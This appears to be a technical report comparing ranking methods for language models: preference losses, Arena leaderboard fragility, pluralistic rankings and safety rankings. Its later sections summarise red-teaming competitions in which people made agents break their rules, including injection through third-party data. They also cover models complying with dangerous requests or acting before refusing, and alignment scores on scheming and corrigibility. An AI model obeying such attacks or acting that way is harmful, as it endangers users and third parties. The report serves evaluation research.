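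The Bradley-Terry loss for a list sums log(1 + e^−(sᵢ − sⱼ)) over all pairs in which response i is better than response j. The Plackett-Luce loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives the whole list. Neither loss depends on how much better one response is than another. Liu and colleagues point out that three responses with quality labels of 0.99, 0.50 and 0.01 count the same as three with labels of 0.51, 0.50 and 0.49.

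Their own loss, LiPO-λ, multiplies each pair's Bradley-Terry loss by a weight:

weight = |gainᵢ − gainⱼ| × |1/log(1 + placeᵢ) − 1/log(1 + placeⱼ)|

where gain = 2^label − 1 and the places come from the policy's current scores. The weight is the amount by which DCG, the total that NDCG is based on, would change if the two responses swapped places. Errors near the top and between responses of very different quality therefore cost most.

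The losses change the scores differently. When the policy ranks three responses correctly but their scores are still almost equal, one training step pushes each score by these amounts, calculated for this report from the formulas and scaled so that the best response gets 1.

| Loss | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry, all pairs | +1.00 | 0.00 | −1.00 |
| Plackett-Luce | +1.00 | +0.25 | −1.25 |
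| LiPO-λ, labels 0.99, 0.50, 0.01 | +1.00 | −0.23 | −0.77 |

Bradley-Terry leaves the middle response unchanged, Plackett-Luce raises it and LiPO-λ lowers it. Plackett-Luce pushes hardest against the worst response, and LiPO-λ pushes hardest for the best. When the labels are 0.51, 0.50 and 0.49, LiPO-λ still pushes each response in the same direction, but its push on the best response is about 50 times smaller because the labels are so close that the order hardly matters.

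Liu and colleagues trained a 770-million-parameter policy on lists of eight responses. A language model compared the policy's answers with reference answers. In a separate evaluation, people either chose the best of three answers, one from each method, or declared a tie.

| Loss | Win rate, Reddit summaries | Win rate, dialogue | People's choice, summaries | People's choice, dialogue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
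| Bradley-Terry, all pairs | 67.1% | 44.8% | 19% | 20% |
| Plackett-Luce | 67.1% | 43.3% | 16% | 20% |
| LiPO-λ | 68.3% | 47.9% | 40% | 27% |

LiPO-λ led in every comparison, although its lead in win rate on the summaries was within the margin of error. Plackett-Luce did not beat Bradley-Terry, even though it models the whole list. On a third dataset, where people had ranked three responses to each prompt, LiPO-λ led Bradley-Terry by 27.1 to 25.5 per cent, a difference of two or three answers across the 155 test prompts.

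These policies are small and old by current standards, and later work has not settled on one loss, though some of it favours lists. *Listwise Direct Preference Optimization with Multi-Dimensional Preference Mixing* (2025) reports average benchmark scores 2.5 to 4.8 points above ordinary DPO on three models, but its method also mixes several kinds of preference, so the gain may not come from lists alone. *Language Chain in Alignment* (2026) uses the LiPO-λ loss to train models across languages.

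Other results favour pairs, at least in practice. *Beyond Pairwise Feedback* (2026) describes work by Lee, Yi and Oh, who proved that Plackett-Luce can learn from less data as lists get longer, if the analysis uses suitably informative observations. In their experiments, however, breaking the same lists into pairs for Bradley-Terry needed less computation and gave better results. *Beyond Pairwise Feedback* also cites a proof by Xu and Kankanhalli that favours Plackett-Luce. When preferences are almost certain, a small change in one can greatly change the predictions for others, and Plackett-Luce is less sensitive to such changes than Bradley-Terry.

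*Aligning Language Model Benchmarks with Pairwise Preferences* (2026) compared three losses based on NDCG, and which of two scored higher depended on the source of the preferences. With one source, the first scored 0.762 and the second 0.755. With another, the first scored 0.753 and the second 0.770. A developer who has decided to use a top-weighted loss therefore still has further choices to test.

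### Does only the order matter?

Sun, Shen and Ton (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-Based Large Language Model Alignment*, question whether the choice of probability model matters much. In best-of-N sampling, any reward model that ranks the responses correctly selects the same one, whatever scores it assigns. They conclude that Bradley-Terry is one option among several and that the real goal is order consistency, which means agreeing with the annotators' preferences as often as possible.

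Their alternative is an ordinary classifier that looks at one response at a time and predicts whether it won its comparison. The predicted log-odds serve as the reward. In more than 12,000 runs, with another reward model as the annotator and best-of-500 sampling as the test, the classifiers generally did better than Bradley-Terry, except when fewer than 10 per cent of the labels were wrong. In the tests of label quality, the simulated annotators made errors at exactly the rates that Bradley-Terry assumes, so a mismatched noise model does not explain why it did worse at higher error rates.

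Comparing responses to different prompts also gave better reward models than comparing responses to the same prompt, especially when the same-prompt responses were similar in quality.

The example with 100 raters supports part of the argument. Bradley-Terry, Plackett-Luce and Mallows all put B first, so best-of-three sampling would return B with any of them. But counting first choices would return A, and the methods differ on second place. Rescaling the scores can't remove these differences because they are differences in order.

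The order B, C, A is the most consistent here, agreeing with 185 of the 300 pairwise preferences. Bradley-Terry's order, B, A, C, agrees with 175. The classifier would also give B, A, C, because it learns how often each item wins, which is 65 per cent of the time for B, 45 per cent for A and 40 per cent for C.

The reason is that Sun and colleagues assume a true quality score that all annotators share, and that annotators make fewer mistakes as the gap in quality grows. In the example, 75 per cent prefer B to C and 55 per cent prefer C to A. If the true order were B, C, A, the gap between B and A would be the largest, so at least 75 per cent should prefer B to A, but only 55 per cent do. When the assumption holds and there is enough data, counting wins and following the majority on each pair give the same order, and the argument works. The simulated annotators in the experiments were designed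 to satisfy this assumption, so the experiments could not show what happens when people disagree about what is good.

A developer can make the same check on real preferences before choosing a model. If the majorities do not grow with distance in the proposed order, and the failure is too large to be chance, then no model that gives each response a single score can reproduce them, whatever loss it is trained with.

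## Public leaderboards of AI systems

A public leaderboard gives each AI system one score, although its voters ask different questions and want different things from an answer. Arena (2026), formerly Chatbot Arena and then LMArena, runs the best-known one. On 22 November 2026, its main text leaderboard ranked 427 models using 9,241,799 votes. The leading scores are so close that a few dozen votes can determine which model ranks first. A ranking rule designed for users who disagree gives a different shortlist. On a smaller leaderboard, three ranking rules produced the same order.

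### How Arena turns votes into scores

Users vote for one of two anonymous answers or declare a tie, and Arena fits the Bradley-Terry model to the results. According to Arena's *FAQ*, the method has long been used for paired comparisons, is quick to compute, and can account for other influences on votes, such as an answer's style.

The basic Bradley-Terry model does not allow for ties. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences* (Huang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) describes Arena's solution, which counts a win as two wins and a tie as one win and one loss. The simplest alternative is to drop the ties, and Arena also publishes a table fitted that way. Its gaps are wider, because ties pull scores together. First and eighth place are 31 points apart, compared with 25 in the main table of 18 November. The same eight models appear to lead in the same order, so the tie rule makes no difference to someone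 choosing among them. The first change is at ninth place, where an Anthropic model, apparently Claude Opus 4.6, moves up from 11th.

The fit also corrects for two biases. Since March 2026, Arena has turned a tenth of its ordinary one-model chats into battles between two models, and since May it has counted the votes from these battles. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) reports that these voters favoured the answer on the left and models from the same company as the one they had been chatting with. Arena added a term for each bias to the difference in scores, and the fit estimates both the terms and the scores from the votes. Without the second correction, a company could gain points because many people were already using its models.

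On public leaderboards, some models have fewer than 1,000 votes and others more than 190,000. Michigan Engineering's *AI leaderboards can be trustworthy by following these tips* (2025) describes a study of ranking systems in which Bradley-Terry was accurate only when every model had a similar number of comparisons. When the numbers were uneven, a new model could look stronger than it was. Glicko, a rating system used in e-sports, gave the most consistent results.

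Arena has since added a reweighting step for models with few battles, and it calculates a confidence interval for every score. If the Bradley-Terry model is right, having few votes makes a score less certain but does not systematically raise it. The interval therefore reflects much of the problem with having few votes, but readers who look only at the rank will not see that uncertainty.

### How much a place is worth

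Arena's scale resembles the Elo ratings used in chess, where a lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one:

chance of winning = 1 / (1 + 10^(−gap/400))

On 22 November the models ranked seventh to tenth scored 1,503, 1,502, 1,502 and 1,501. The table shows what this gap and two larger ones mean. The last column gives the number of direct votes between the two models needed to shrink the 95 per cent margin of error to the size of the lead.

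| Places compared | Gap in points | Higher model's expected share of wins | Direct votes needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 and 10 | 2 | 50.3% | 116,000 |
| 1 and 2 | 7 | 51.0% | 9,500 |
| 1 and 10 | 26 | 53.7% | 700 |

Huang and colleagues write the scale with natural logarithms, which would make the first figure 50.1 per cent. Either way, users would hardly notice the difference between seventh and tenth place.

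The models in seventh to tenth place on Arena are all versions of Anthropic's Claude. Arena lists their median cost per task as 7 cents for seventh place, 24 cents for eighth, 46 cents for ninth and 6 cents for tenth. A buyer who chose the ninth-place model over the tenth because of its rank would pay more than seven times as much per task for a one-point lead.

Arena now reports two figures for each model's position. The raw rank is its place when models are sorted by score. The rank spread runs from the best to the worst rank that the confidence intervals allow:

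best rank = 1 + number of models whose whole interval lies above this model's

worst rank = 1 + number of other models whose upper limit is above this model's lower limit

These were the top eight on 18 November, in Arena's table:

| Raw rank | Model | Score | Votes | Rank spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gemini 4 Carbon | 1526 ± 10 | 4,273 | 1 to 3 |
| 2 | Gemini 4 Argon | 1522 ± 5 | 20,779 | 1 to 3 |
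| 3 | Muse Wonder | 1511 ± 6 | 12,696 | 1 to 8 |
| 4 | Claude Opus 5.5 | 1507 ± 6 | 15,793 | 3 to 10 |
| 5 | Claude Fable 5 | 1504 ± 4 | 45,469 | 3 to 10 |
| 6 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 1503 ± 3 | 84,375 | 3 to 11 |
| 7 | Claude Fable 5.1 | 1502 ± 5 | 20,511 | 3 to 14 |
| 8 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 1501 ± 4 | 64,260 | 3 to 14 |

Three models could be first on this reckoning. The model in first place has the fewest votes of the eight and the widest interval.

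### Removing a handful of votes

A confidence interval describes how much a score would vary if Arena collected a new random sample of votes. Huang and colleagues instead asked how few of the existing votes an analyst could remove and still change the leader.

Testing every possible set of votes would take far too long, so the study used a shortcut. It fitted the scores, then estimated how much removing each vote alone would change the gap between two models. It removed the votes whose removal was estimated to narrow the gap most, refitted the scores and checked whether the order had changed. Every reported reversal is real because the refit is exact, but the search can miss a smaller set of votes that would also reverse the order.

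A vote's influence on a model's score depends largely on how surprising the result was. If a strong model has a 95 per cent chance of beating a weak one, a win differs from that prediction by 0.05 and a loss by 0.95. Removing a loss therefore moves the strong model's score about 19 times as far as removing a win.

| Leaderboard | Who judged | Votes | Removals that changed first place | Share of votes |
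|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | Users | 57,477 | 2 | 0.003% |
| Chatbot Arena | LLM judge | 49,938 | 9 | 0.02% |
| Vision Arena | Users | 29,845 | 28 | 0.09% |
| WebDev Arena | Users | 10,501 | 18 | 0.17% |
| Search Arena | Users | 24,469 | 61 | 0.25% |
| MT-bench | LLM judge | 2,400 | 40 | 1.7% |
| MT-bench | Experts | 3,355 | 92 | 2.7% |

On Chatbot Arena, removing two votes moved GPT-4-1106-preview above GPT-4-0125-preview. In those votes, GPT-4-1106-preview had lost to much weaker models, ranked 43rd and 45th. GPT-5.1, used as an LLM judge, rated both votes as untypical of what users prefer.

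By November 2026, each of these two old models had more than 90,000 votes, and Arena gave both a score of 1,313. Two votes could decide first place because the models were practically equal, so it would have been a mistake to treat either one as the clear winner.

Removing votes at random has much less effect. When Huang and colleagues removed 1 per cent of the votes 100 times, the leader stayed the same in 77 of the trials on Chatbot Arena and in every trial on the other leaderboards. The problem also occurs outside AI. In a dataset of 109,892 basketball games, removing 17 games changed the top team.

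Huang and colleagues suggest that MT-bench is more robust because experts judged answers to 80 carefully designed questions. MT-bench also has only six models, which makes a near-tie for first place less likely. The results cannot distinguish between these explanations.

Arena now has about 160 times as many votes as that Chatbot Arena dataset, but new models still have few. On 18 November, Gemini 4 Carbon had 4,273 votes and led Gemini 4 Argon by four points. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, each of Carbon's wins against an equal opponent added about 0.08 points to its score, so removing about 50 of those wins would have put Argon first. This estimate ignores Arena's reweighting.

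### Fragile at the top, stable overall

*A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation* (Oyarhoseini, Lin and Karimi, 2026) extended the method to adding and reversing votes. On the same Chatbot Arena data, reversing three votes changed the leader. Adding nine also changed it, even in a version of the test where the higher-ranked model won every added battle and only the choice of pairs was deliberate.

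To change the ranking on Chatbot Arena, their search had to remove five votes, whereas Huang and colleagues had found a set of two. On WebDev Arena it had to remove 179, compared with Huang and colleagues' 18. Reversing a vote has about the same effect as removing two, and 12 reversals were enough on WebDev Arena, so the count of 179 is probably due to a poor search rather than a robust leaderboard. All of these counts are upper bounds, and the true minimum may be lower.

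Whether a leaderboard counts as stable depends on the measure. After Oyarhoseini and colleagues reversed 30 carefully chosen votes on a leaderboard of 64 models, the new order still had a tau of about 0.985 with the old one, so only about 15 of the 2,016 pairs of models had changed places. A company advertising first place would not call that stable, even though a researcher studying the whole list would.

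The same disagreement appears when they compare seven datasets by robustness, with higher scores for more robust ones:

| Dataset | Robustness of first place (rank of 7) | Robustness of whole order, by tau (rank of 7) |
|---|---|---|
| Tennis, ten players | 0.072 (1) | 0.474 (7) |
| MT-bench, experts | 0.048 (2) | 0.985 (4) |
| Chatbot Arena, users | 0.001 (6) | 0.993 (1) |

Taking confidence intervals into account makes the order harder to change. Oyarhoseini and colleagues tested a stricter kind of reversal, in which the lower-ranked model's whole interval must end up above the higher-ranked model's. This took about 13 times as many changes on average as an ordinary reversal, but often still less than 1 per cent of the votes.

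Removing a whole model can have a larger effect, and leaderboards do this when they retire old models. Removing the most influential model on Chatbot Arena, along with the 6 per cent of votes that involved it, changed the ranks of 28 others, one of them by ten places. If Bradley-Terry described the votes perfectly, removing a model would only make the remaining scores less certain.

The calculation that finds fragile results could also help someone manipulate a leaderboard. In simulations, it needed fewer votes than an earlier method to raise or lower a chosen model's rank. Operators can use the same calculation to check whether a new result depends on very few votes and, if it does, collect more before announcing a leader.

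### When users disagree

More votes do not help if groups of users want different things. *Pluralistic Leaderboards* (Haghtalab, Procaccia and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with six models. Sixty per cent of users rank them A, B, C, D, E, F, and the other 40 per cent rank them in reverse order. Bradley-Terry follows the majority on every pair and returns the majority's ranking. A user from the minority who tries the top three models gets their three least favourite.

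An operator cannot detect this from votes on pairs alone. Haghtalab and colleagues construct a second population that gives the same 60–40 result on every pair, but in which everyone's favourite is A, B or C. The same leaderboard serves the second population well and the first badly. An operator needs several votes from each user to tell the two populations apart.

Their proposed standard is local stability. A shortlist of k models is stable if no model outside it is preferred to everything on it by more than 1/k of users. In the first population, F causes the trouble:

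| Shortlist | Users who prefer F to all of it | Most that the standard allows | Stable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B | 40% | 50% | Yes |
| A, B, C | 40% | 33% | No |
| A, B, C, D | 40% | 25% | No |
| A, B, C, D, E | 40% | 20% | No |

Moving F up to third place makes every shortlist stable. The standard doesn't determine which model should be first, because with k = 1 it is met even if every user prefers another model. It is relevant to a company that will offer several models, just as the answer in the earlier example of 100 divided raters was different for one item and for two.

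Haghtalab and colleagues propose two ways to build such a ranking. Both choose models that represent many users, set those users aside and then choose for the rest. The first builds shortlists of increasing size and joins them together. The second adds one model at a time. Only the first has a proven guarantee. With shortlists that double in size, it limits the share of dissatisfied users to about 64/k for a list of k models, so it rules out nothing until the list has more than 64 models. For shorter lists, the evidence comes from simulations.

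The main simulation used about 140,000 Arena votes. It kept the 20 highest-ranked models, fitted a Bradley-Terry order for each of the 20 largest prompt categories, and treated each category as a group of users whose rankings vary around that order. When the variation within groups was small, Bradley-Terry's top four and top five were both unstable. With moderate variation, only the top five was unstable, and with large variation, every shortlist was stable. Both new methods were stable at all three levels of variation.

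These are the top fives from one run with small variation:

| Place | Bradley-Terry | Joined shortlists | One at a time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
| 2 | ChatGPT-4o | ChatGPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Pro, March preview |
| 3 | Grok 3 preview | Gemini 2.5 Pro, March preview | ChatGPT-4o |
| 4 | o3 | o3 | DeepSeek-R1 |
| 5 | DeepSeek-R1 | Llama 4 Maverick | Grok 4 |

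The March preview of Gemini 2.5 Pro replaces Grok 3 on the shortlist under both new methods. Bradley-Terry ranks the preview sixth, although it came first in the two largest categories, which together make up 30 per cent of the simulated users. That share exceeds the standard's limit for a shortlist of four or five, but not for one of three, which is consistent with the results.

This example also shows a weakness of local stability, which counts a slight preference between two similar models as heavily as a strong preference between very different ones. The preview is an earlier version of the model already in first place, so adding it gives users little that is new.

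The simulated disagreement may also be too large. The smallest categories each have only about 2 per cent of the votes, so some of the differences between their rankings are probably noise. Real people also ask about more than one category. Haghtalab and colleagues could not apply their methods directly to Arena's existing votes, because the methods choose which models to show each user next. In one run, half of the users had to make at least 24 comparisons under the first method and at least five under the second. A buyer with a particular use in mind can more easily consult a leaderboard for the relevant category.

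### Three rules, one order

Sometimes the choice of ranking rule makes no difference. *DashArena* (Wang and Deng, 2026) tested seven language models on building interactive dashboards, which are pages of linked charts for exploring data. The original human-made dashboards were included as an eighth competitor. An LLM judge compared the dashboards in pairs, and its verdicts matched the majority of human annotators 79.8 per cent of the time.

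Three methods of combining the verdicts ranked the eight systems in the same order, with GPT-5.5 first and Grok 4.3 last. The methods were Bradley-Terry, average win rate, and the Thurstone-Mosteller model, which replaces Bradley-Terry's logistic curve with a normal curve.

The two curves are very similar. In the earlier example, where A beat B three times in four and B beat C equally often, Bradley-Terry gave A a 90 per cent chance against C, and Thurstone-Mosteller would give it 91 per cent. As with the recommendation algorithms, average win rates give the same order as Bradley-Terry when every competitor meets every other equally often. DashArena came close to that. Its eight competitors make 28 pairs, which gives 3,360 comparisons over 120 tasks, and 3,325 of these were usable.

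Win rates can mislead when opponents differ. In this constructed example, each pair has met 100 times:

- X beats W 80 times
- Y beats S 55 times
- S beats W 90 times

If model X wins 80 per cent of its comparisons with model W, and model Y wins 55 per cent of its comparisons with model S, X has the higher win rate. But S is much stronger than W, and the Bradley-Terry model, which adjusts for the strength of opponents, gives Y a 73 per cent chance of beating X. Arena has nearly 91,000 possible pairs of models, many of which have never been compared directly, so it cannot rely on plain win rates.

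The ranking rules are therefore most likely to agree when every pair of models has been compared, vote counts are similar, and the gaps between models are clear. Clear gaps matter less if every pair has been compared. On DashArena, all three rules put several models in the middle of the ranking in the same order, even though their confidence intervals overlapped.

Other choices had more effect. Giving each topic equal weight swapped the ranks of DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemini 3.5 Flash. When Gemini 3.1 Pro replaced the judge on a sample of 560 pairs of dashboards, two of the 28 pairs of competitors changed order.

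Wang and Deng also refitted the leaderboard on 300 random samples of 100 tasks, and the same competitor came first every time. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because each sample contained five sixths of the tasks. GPT-5.5's confidence interval still overlaps that of the human dashboards. The three rules used the same verdicts, so any luck in those verdicts would have helped GPT-5.5 under all three.

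### Which models could be first?

The usual large-sample theory for confidence intervals does not apply to ranks because ranks are whole numbers, and simple resampling fails when scores are nearly tied (Chandra and Xie, 2025, *Finite-Sample Valid Rank Confidence Sets*).

On 18 November, Gemini 4 Carbon led Gemini 4 Argon by four points at the top of Arena's table. If the errors in their scores are independent, the margin of error for that gap is √(10² + 5²), or about 11 points. Resampling the votes would put Carbon ahead about three times in four, but this is weak evidence that Carbon is better, because two equally good models would show a gap of at least four points about half the time.

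A rank confidence set lists the ranks that are consistent with the data. Chandra and Xie review a method by Klein and colleagues that gives each score an interval, with the intervals wide enough to contain all the true scores at once with 95 per cent confidence. For each interval, the method then counts how many others lie entirely above it and how many entirely below, as Arena does for its rank spread.

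An ordinary 95 per cent interval misses the true value one time in 20, so with 427 models about 21 intervals would miss. The simplest correction for this makes every interval about twice as wide. With the margins doubled, four models could have been first on 18 November, and two more were exactly on the boundary.

Other methods test the gaps between models directly. Muse Wonder, in third place, was 11 points behind Argon, and the margin of error for that gap was about 8 points. A test of this pair alone would count the two models as different, even though Arena's rank spread allows Muse Wonder to be first. But a reader who picks out this pair after looking at hundreds of models needs the wider margin of about 16 points, under which the two are tied again.

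Chandra and Xie's method simulates the random noise many times and keeps the orders that are compatible with the data. Its guarantee does not require a large sample, and it also covers Plackett-Luce rankings.

When more than one model's confidence set includes first place, the data support only calling those models tied for first. This is a better test than the one Arena suggests, which calls two models tied if their rank spreads overlap. By Arena's definition, Carbon was tied with the eighth-place model, Claude Opus 4.7, because either could have been third. Yet their score intervals did not overlap, since Carbon's started at 1,516 and Claude Opus 4.7's ended at 1,505.

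By 22 November Carbon's lead over Argon had grown to seven points, still within the earlier margin of 11. Even if the true gap were 15 points, the upper limit in the 18 November table, Carbon would receive only 52 per cent of the votes between the two. Argon's median cost per task was 3 cents and Carbon's was 5, so a buyer with no other reason to prefer Carbon could reasonably choose Argon.

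## Safety rankings and limited review

The leading models on Arena are so close that a buyer loses little by picking the wrong one. Safety rankings compare models on failures that are rarer and can do serious harm. Companies use these rankings to decide whether to deploy a system and which of its outputs people should check. The order of the models can depend on whether the ranking measures failures per attempt or over many attempts, and on whether it averages across kinds of failure or uses each model's worst kind.

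### Violations per attempt

In March and April 2025, nearly 2,000 people took part in a competition to make AI agents break their rules. The security company Gray Swan ran the competition, and its sponsors included the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems. The 22 agents were language models with simulated tools, such as a database of patient records. Each of the 44 scenarios had a rule that the agent had to follow, such as never showing one patient another patient's records. Zou, Lin and colleagues report in *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) that participants made about 1.8 million attempts and caused more than 60,000 violations.

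Gray Swan's *Agent Red-Teaming Leaderboard* ranks the agents by violations per chat. Claude 3.7 Sonnet with reasoning came first, with 1,636 violations in 112,513 chats, or 1.45 per cent. Llama 3.3 70B came last with 6.48 per cent. The rate across all agents was 3.4 per cent.

The same competition can also be scored by whether anyone ever caused a violation. By that measure, all 22 agents tie for last place, because participants caused violations by every agent in every scenario. Five participants each came close to doing this alone. The leaderboard counts a violation once per participant, agent and scenario, so the highest possible total was 22 agents × 44 scenarios = 968, and these five each reached 924.

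How long each agent lasted is a less extreme measure. New scenarios opened each week, and Gray Swan paid a prize to the first person to break a given agent in all of that week's scenarios. The table ranks the 20 agents that took part from the start, and the one that lasted longest ranks first. The ranks were calculated for this report from the published times.

| Agent's model | Violations per chat (rank of 20) | Held out, first week (rank) | Held out, fourth week (rank) |
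|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with reasoning | 1.45% (1) | 2 | 7 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1.61% (2) | 1 | 15 |
| GPT-4o | 2.42% (4) | 3 | 2 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 2.45% (5) | 8 | 1 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 6.48% (20) | 20 | 20 |

Spearman's rho between the per-chat order and the time order was 0.72 in the first week and 0.52 in the fourth. The time between the first agent to be defeated and the last shrank from almost four days to less than two. The times are a rough measure, because participants chose which agents to attack first and the scenarios changed each week. Still, someone choosing between the two versions of Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o would have seen a clear order in the per-chat rates and a different order in the last week's times.

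An average over scenarios also hides where an agent is weak. Zou and colleagues found a success rate of 27.1 per cent when the attack arrived in data from a third party, against 5.7 per cent when the participant typed it into the chat. Both rates are well above most of those on the leaderboard, probably because the paper calculates success per session and the leaderboard calculates it per chat. A company whose agent will read strangers' emails should look at the rate for third-party data, even if a ranking uses the average.

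### Ten attempts and a hundred

Zou and colleagues turned the competition's results into a benchmark of 4,700 successful attacks and tested 19 models on it, including two that had not taken part. With one attempt per behaviour, the models' violation rates ranged from 20 to 60 per cent. With ten attempts, the rate was close to 100 per cent for most models, and with 100 attempts, most models failed on nearly all behaviours. The single-attempt score therefore separates the models better than the ten-attempt score, which is nearly the same for most of them.

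A short calculation shows why. If each attempt has the same chance p of causing a violation, and the attempts are independent, then

chance of at least one violation in k attempts = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

The table applies this to the best and worst rates in the competition and to the two ends of the benchmark's single-attempt range.

| Attempts | Competition, best (1.45%) | Competition, worst (6.48%) | Gap, points | Benchmark, best (20%) | Benchmark, worst (60%) | Gap, points |
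|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 6% | 5 | 20% | 60% | 40 |
| 10 | 14% | 49% | 35 | 89% | 100% | 11 |
| 30 | 35% | 87% | 51 | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| 100 | 77% | 100% | 23 | 100% | 100% | 0 |

At the competition's rates, a score over about 30 attempts separates the agents best. Two attempts are enough on the benchmark because its attacks had all worked before, and more attempts only push every model's score towards the maximum. For a repeated-attempt score to still rank models, the tester has to choose a number of attempts that suits the strength of the attacks.

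High scores for every model are still useful because they show that a company cannot solve the problem by switching to a better-ranked model and needs other safeguards, such as limits on what the agent can do. Zou (2025) reported in *Current State of AI Agent Security*, a talk that covered tests of 50 agents, that 15 to 50 per cent of attacks also worked on other models, so a second model may also be a poor backup.

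### A system that fails rarely everywhere and one that fails often in one place

In the calculation above, extra attempts shrink the gap but never reverse the order, because each agent's failure rate is constant across scenarios. The order can reverse if failures are spread out in one system and concentrated in another. Suppose system X violates its policy in 0.5 per cent of attempts in every scenario. System Y does so in 15 per cent of attempts for one of every twenty scenarios, and never in the others.

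X looks better than Y when failures are measured per attempt. Its average failure rate is 0.5 per cent, compared with 0.75 per cent for Y, and its failure rate in its worst scenario is also 0.5 per cent, compared with 15 per cent for Y. The next table shows the share of scenarios in which each system has failed at least once.

| Attempts per scenario | X | Y |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5% | 0.75% |
| 5 | 2.5% | 2.8% |
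| 7 | 3.4% | 3.4% |
| 10 | 4.9% | 4.0% |
| 100 | 39% | 5% |
| 1,000 | 99% | 5% |

The order of X and Y changes at the seventh attempt. With enough attempts, X will fail in every scenario, but Y can never fail in more than 5 per cent of them.

X is the better choice if most users make one request and nobody tries repeatedly, since it causes a third fewer violations. Y is better against persistent attackers if the company can identify the scenario where Y is weak and avoid using it there, because Y has no failures elsewhere. If the company cannot do that and the weak scenario is the dangerous one, such as deleting records, X is better because after 100 attempts in that scenario it has a 39 per cent chance of having failed, while Y is practically certain to have failed.

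If an attacker needs only one violation of any kind, the choice between X and Y is almost irrelevant, because both will almost certainly fail at least once over 20 scenarios with 100 attempts each. With one attempt per scenario, X fails at least once 10 per cent of the time and Y 15 per cent.

### How much real failures are concentrated

On 3 December 2026, Arena released its first safety ranking of agents, which includes both kinds of score. 凤凰网's *首份AI智能体安全榜出炉* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes the test. Arena took 735 dangerous requests from 180,000 real conversations and ran each one five times on 15 models with downloadable weights, in a sandbox without internet access. Other models judged whether the agent had helped.

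On average, the models complied in 15 per cent of runs, and with 28.8 per cent of requests at least once in five runs. For MiniMax M3.1 Flash, the worst model, the figures were 44.2 and 68.3 per cent. If its runs had been independent, with the same chance of compliance for every request, the second figure would have been 95 per cent. The model therefore usually carries out some requests and reliably refuses others. Applying the formula above to a per-attempt average will overstate how many requests eventually succeed.

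Per-run compliance rates don't determine how models would rank by the share of requests they complied with at least once in five runs. Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small, which ranked first, complied in 3.6 per cent of runs, so it must have complied at least once with between 3.6 and 18 per cent of requests. The share would be 3.6 per cent if it complied in all five runs whenever it complied at all, and 18 per cent if it never complied with the same request twice. For the runner-up, Kimi K3.1 Pro, which complied in 8.4 per cent of runs, the range is 8.4 to 42 per cent. These ranges overlap, so the two models could change places. MiniMax's per-run rate of 68.3 per cent is above both ranges, so it would rank behind them on either metric.

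The definition of failure matters too. In 29.5 per cent of cases, according to the report, a model took an action before refusing. These runs pass if only the final answer is scored, even when the agent has already sent a message. Some of the early actions were probably harmless, such as opening a file, so counting all these runs as failures would overstate the failure rate.

### The price of a successful attack

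Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* currently scores safeguards against chemical and biological misuse mainly by the chance that one attempt breaks them. In November 2026 the chemical score was 1.4 per cent for GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7 per cent for Gemini 4 Neon. If attempts were independent, the chance of at least one break in four attempts on Astra would be about the same as in one attempt on Neon. The one-attempt score is therefore most informative for a service that suspends accounts quickly. A score over many attempts is closer to the real risk for a service that lets people keep trying, or for a model that people run on their own computers.

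Cost is another way to measure persistence. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research organisation FAR.AI, ranks models by how much an attacker would have to spend to get reliable help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. Of four models tested in the same way, testers broke Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro for under $300 each, but did not break Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. Unlike a success rate, cost is not capped at 100 per cent, so it can separate models that would all fail eventually. The test still cannot rank the two unbroken models against each other, because it gives only a minimum cost for each.

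### An average over 37 behaviours

Alignment leaderboards combine many kinds of failure into one score. *Pressure Reveals Character* (Petrova and Burden, 2026) tested 24 models on 904 scenarios covering 37 behaviours in six categories: honesty, safety, non-manipulation, robustness, corrigibility (accepting correction and shutdown) and scheming. Claude Opus 4.5 scored each conversation from 1 to 5, and a 4 or 5 counted as a pass. The ranking uses each model's pass rate over all scenarios.

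Ranking by the average score instead makes little difference. It reverses the order of five of the 276 pairs of models and leaves the top seven in place. Grok 4.1 moves the most, from eighth to 11th. It passed about one more scenario than Kimi K2 but averaged 3.72 to Kimi K2's 3.81, so either its failures were worse or fewer of its passes were perfect.

Ranking models by their worst category would probably change the winner. Claude 4.5 Sonnet is first overall with an average of 4.66, but it scores 4.03 on robustness, its weakest category. GPT-5.2, third overall with 4.53, is also weakest on robustness but probably scores above 4.03. OpenAI's four models average 4.43 on robustness, compared with 3.92 for Anthropic's three. For GPT-5.2 to score below 4.03, the other three OpenAI models would have to average more than 4.56 on robustness, and their overall averages are only 4.28, 3.82 and 3.69.

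The overall ranking gives this weakness little weight because every scenario counts equally. Robustness has 75 scenarios (8 per cent of the total), while non-manipulation has 239. A perfect robustness score would raise Claude 4.5 Sonnet's overall average by only 0.08.

A small category also makes a worst-category ranking noisy. The judge's scores had a standard deviation of about 1.4, which gives a margin of error of roughly 0.3 points for a category of 75 scenarios and 0.1 for the whole test. GPT-5.2's likely lead on robustness is not much larger than the category margin.

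Petrova and Burden found that models good at one behaviour tended to be good at the others, and that a single factor explained 60 per cent of the variance. This suggests that an average and a worst-category score will often agree. But the factor predicts robustness, where the best models are weakest, less well than it predicts most of the other categories, so the overall score is less informative about robustness.

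Scores on individual behaviours differ even more. On protecting private information, Claude 4.5 Sonnet scores 5.00, Gemini 2.5 Pro 1.56 and GPT-4o 1.67, although the last two average about 3.7 overall. A clinic choosing a system to handle patient records should use the score for that behaviour rather than the overall score or the worst category.

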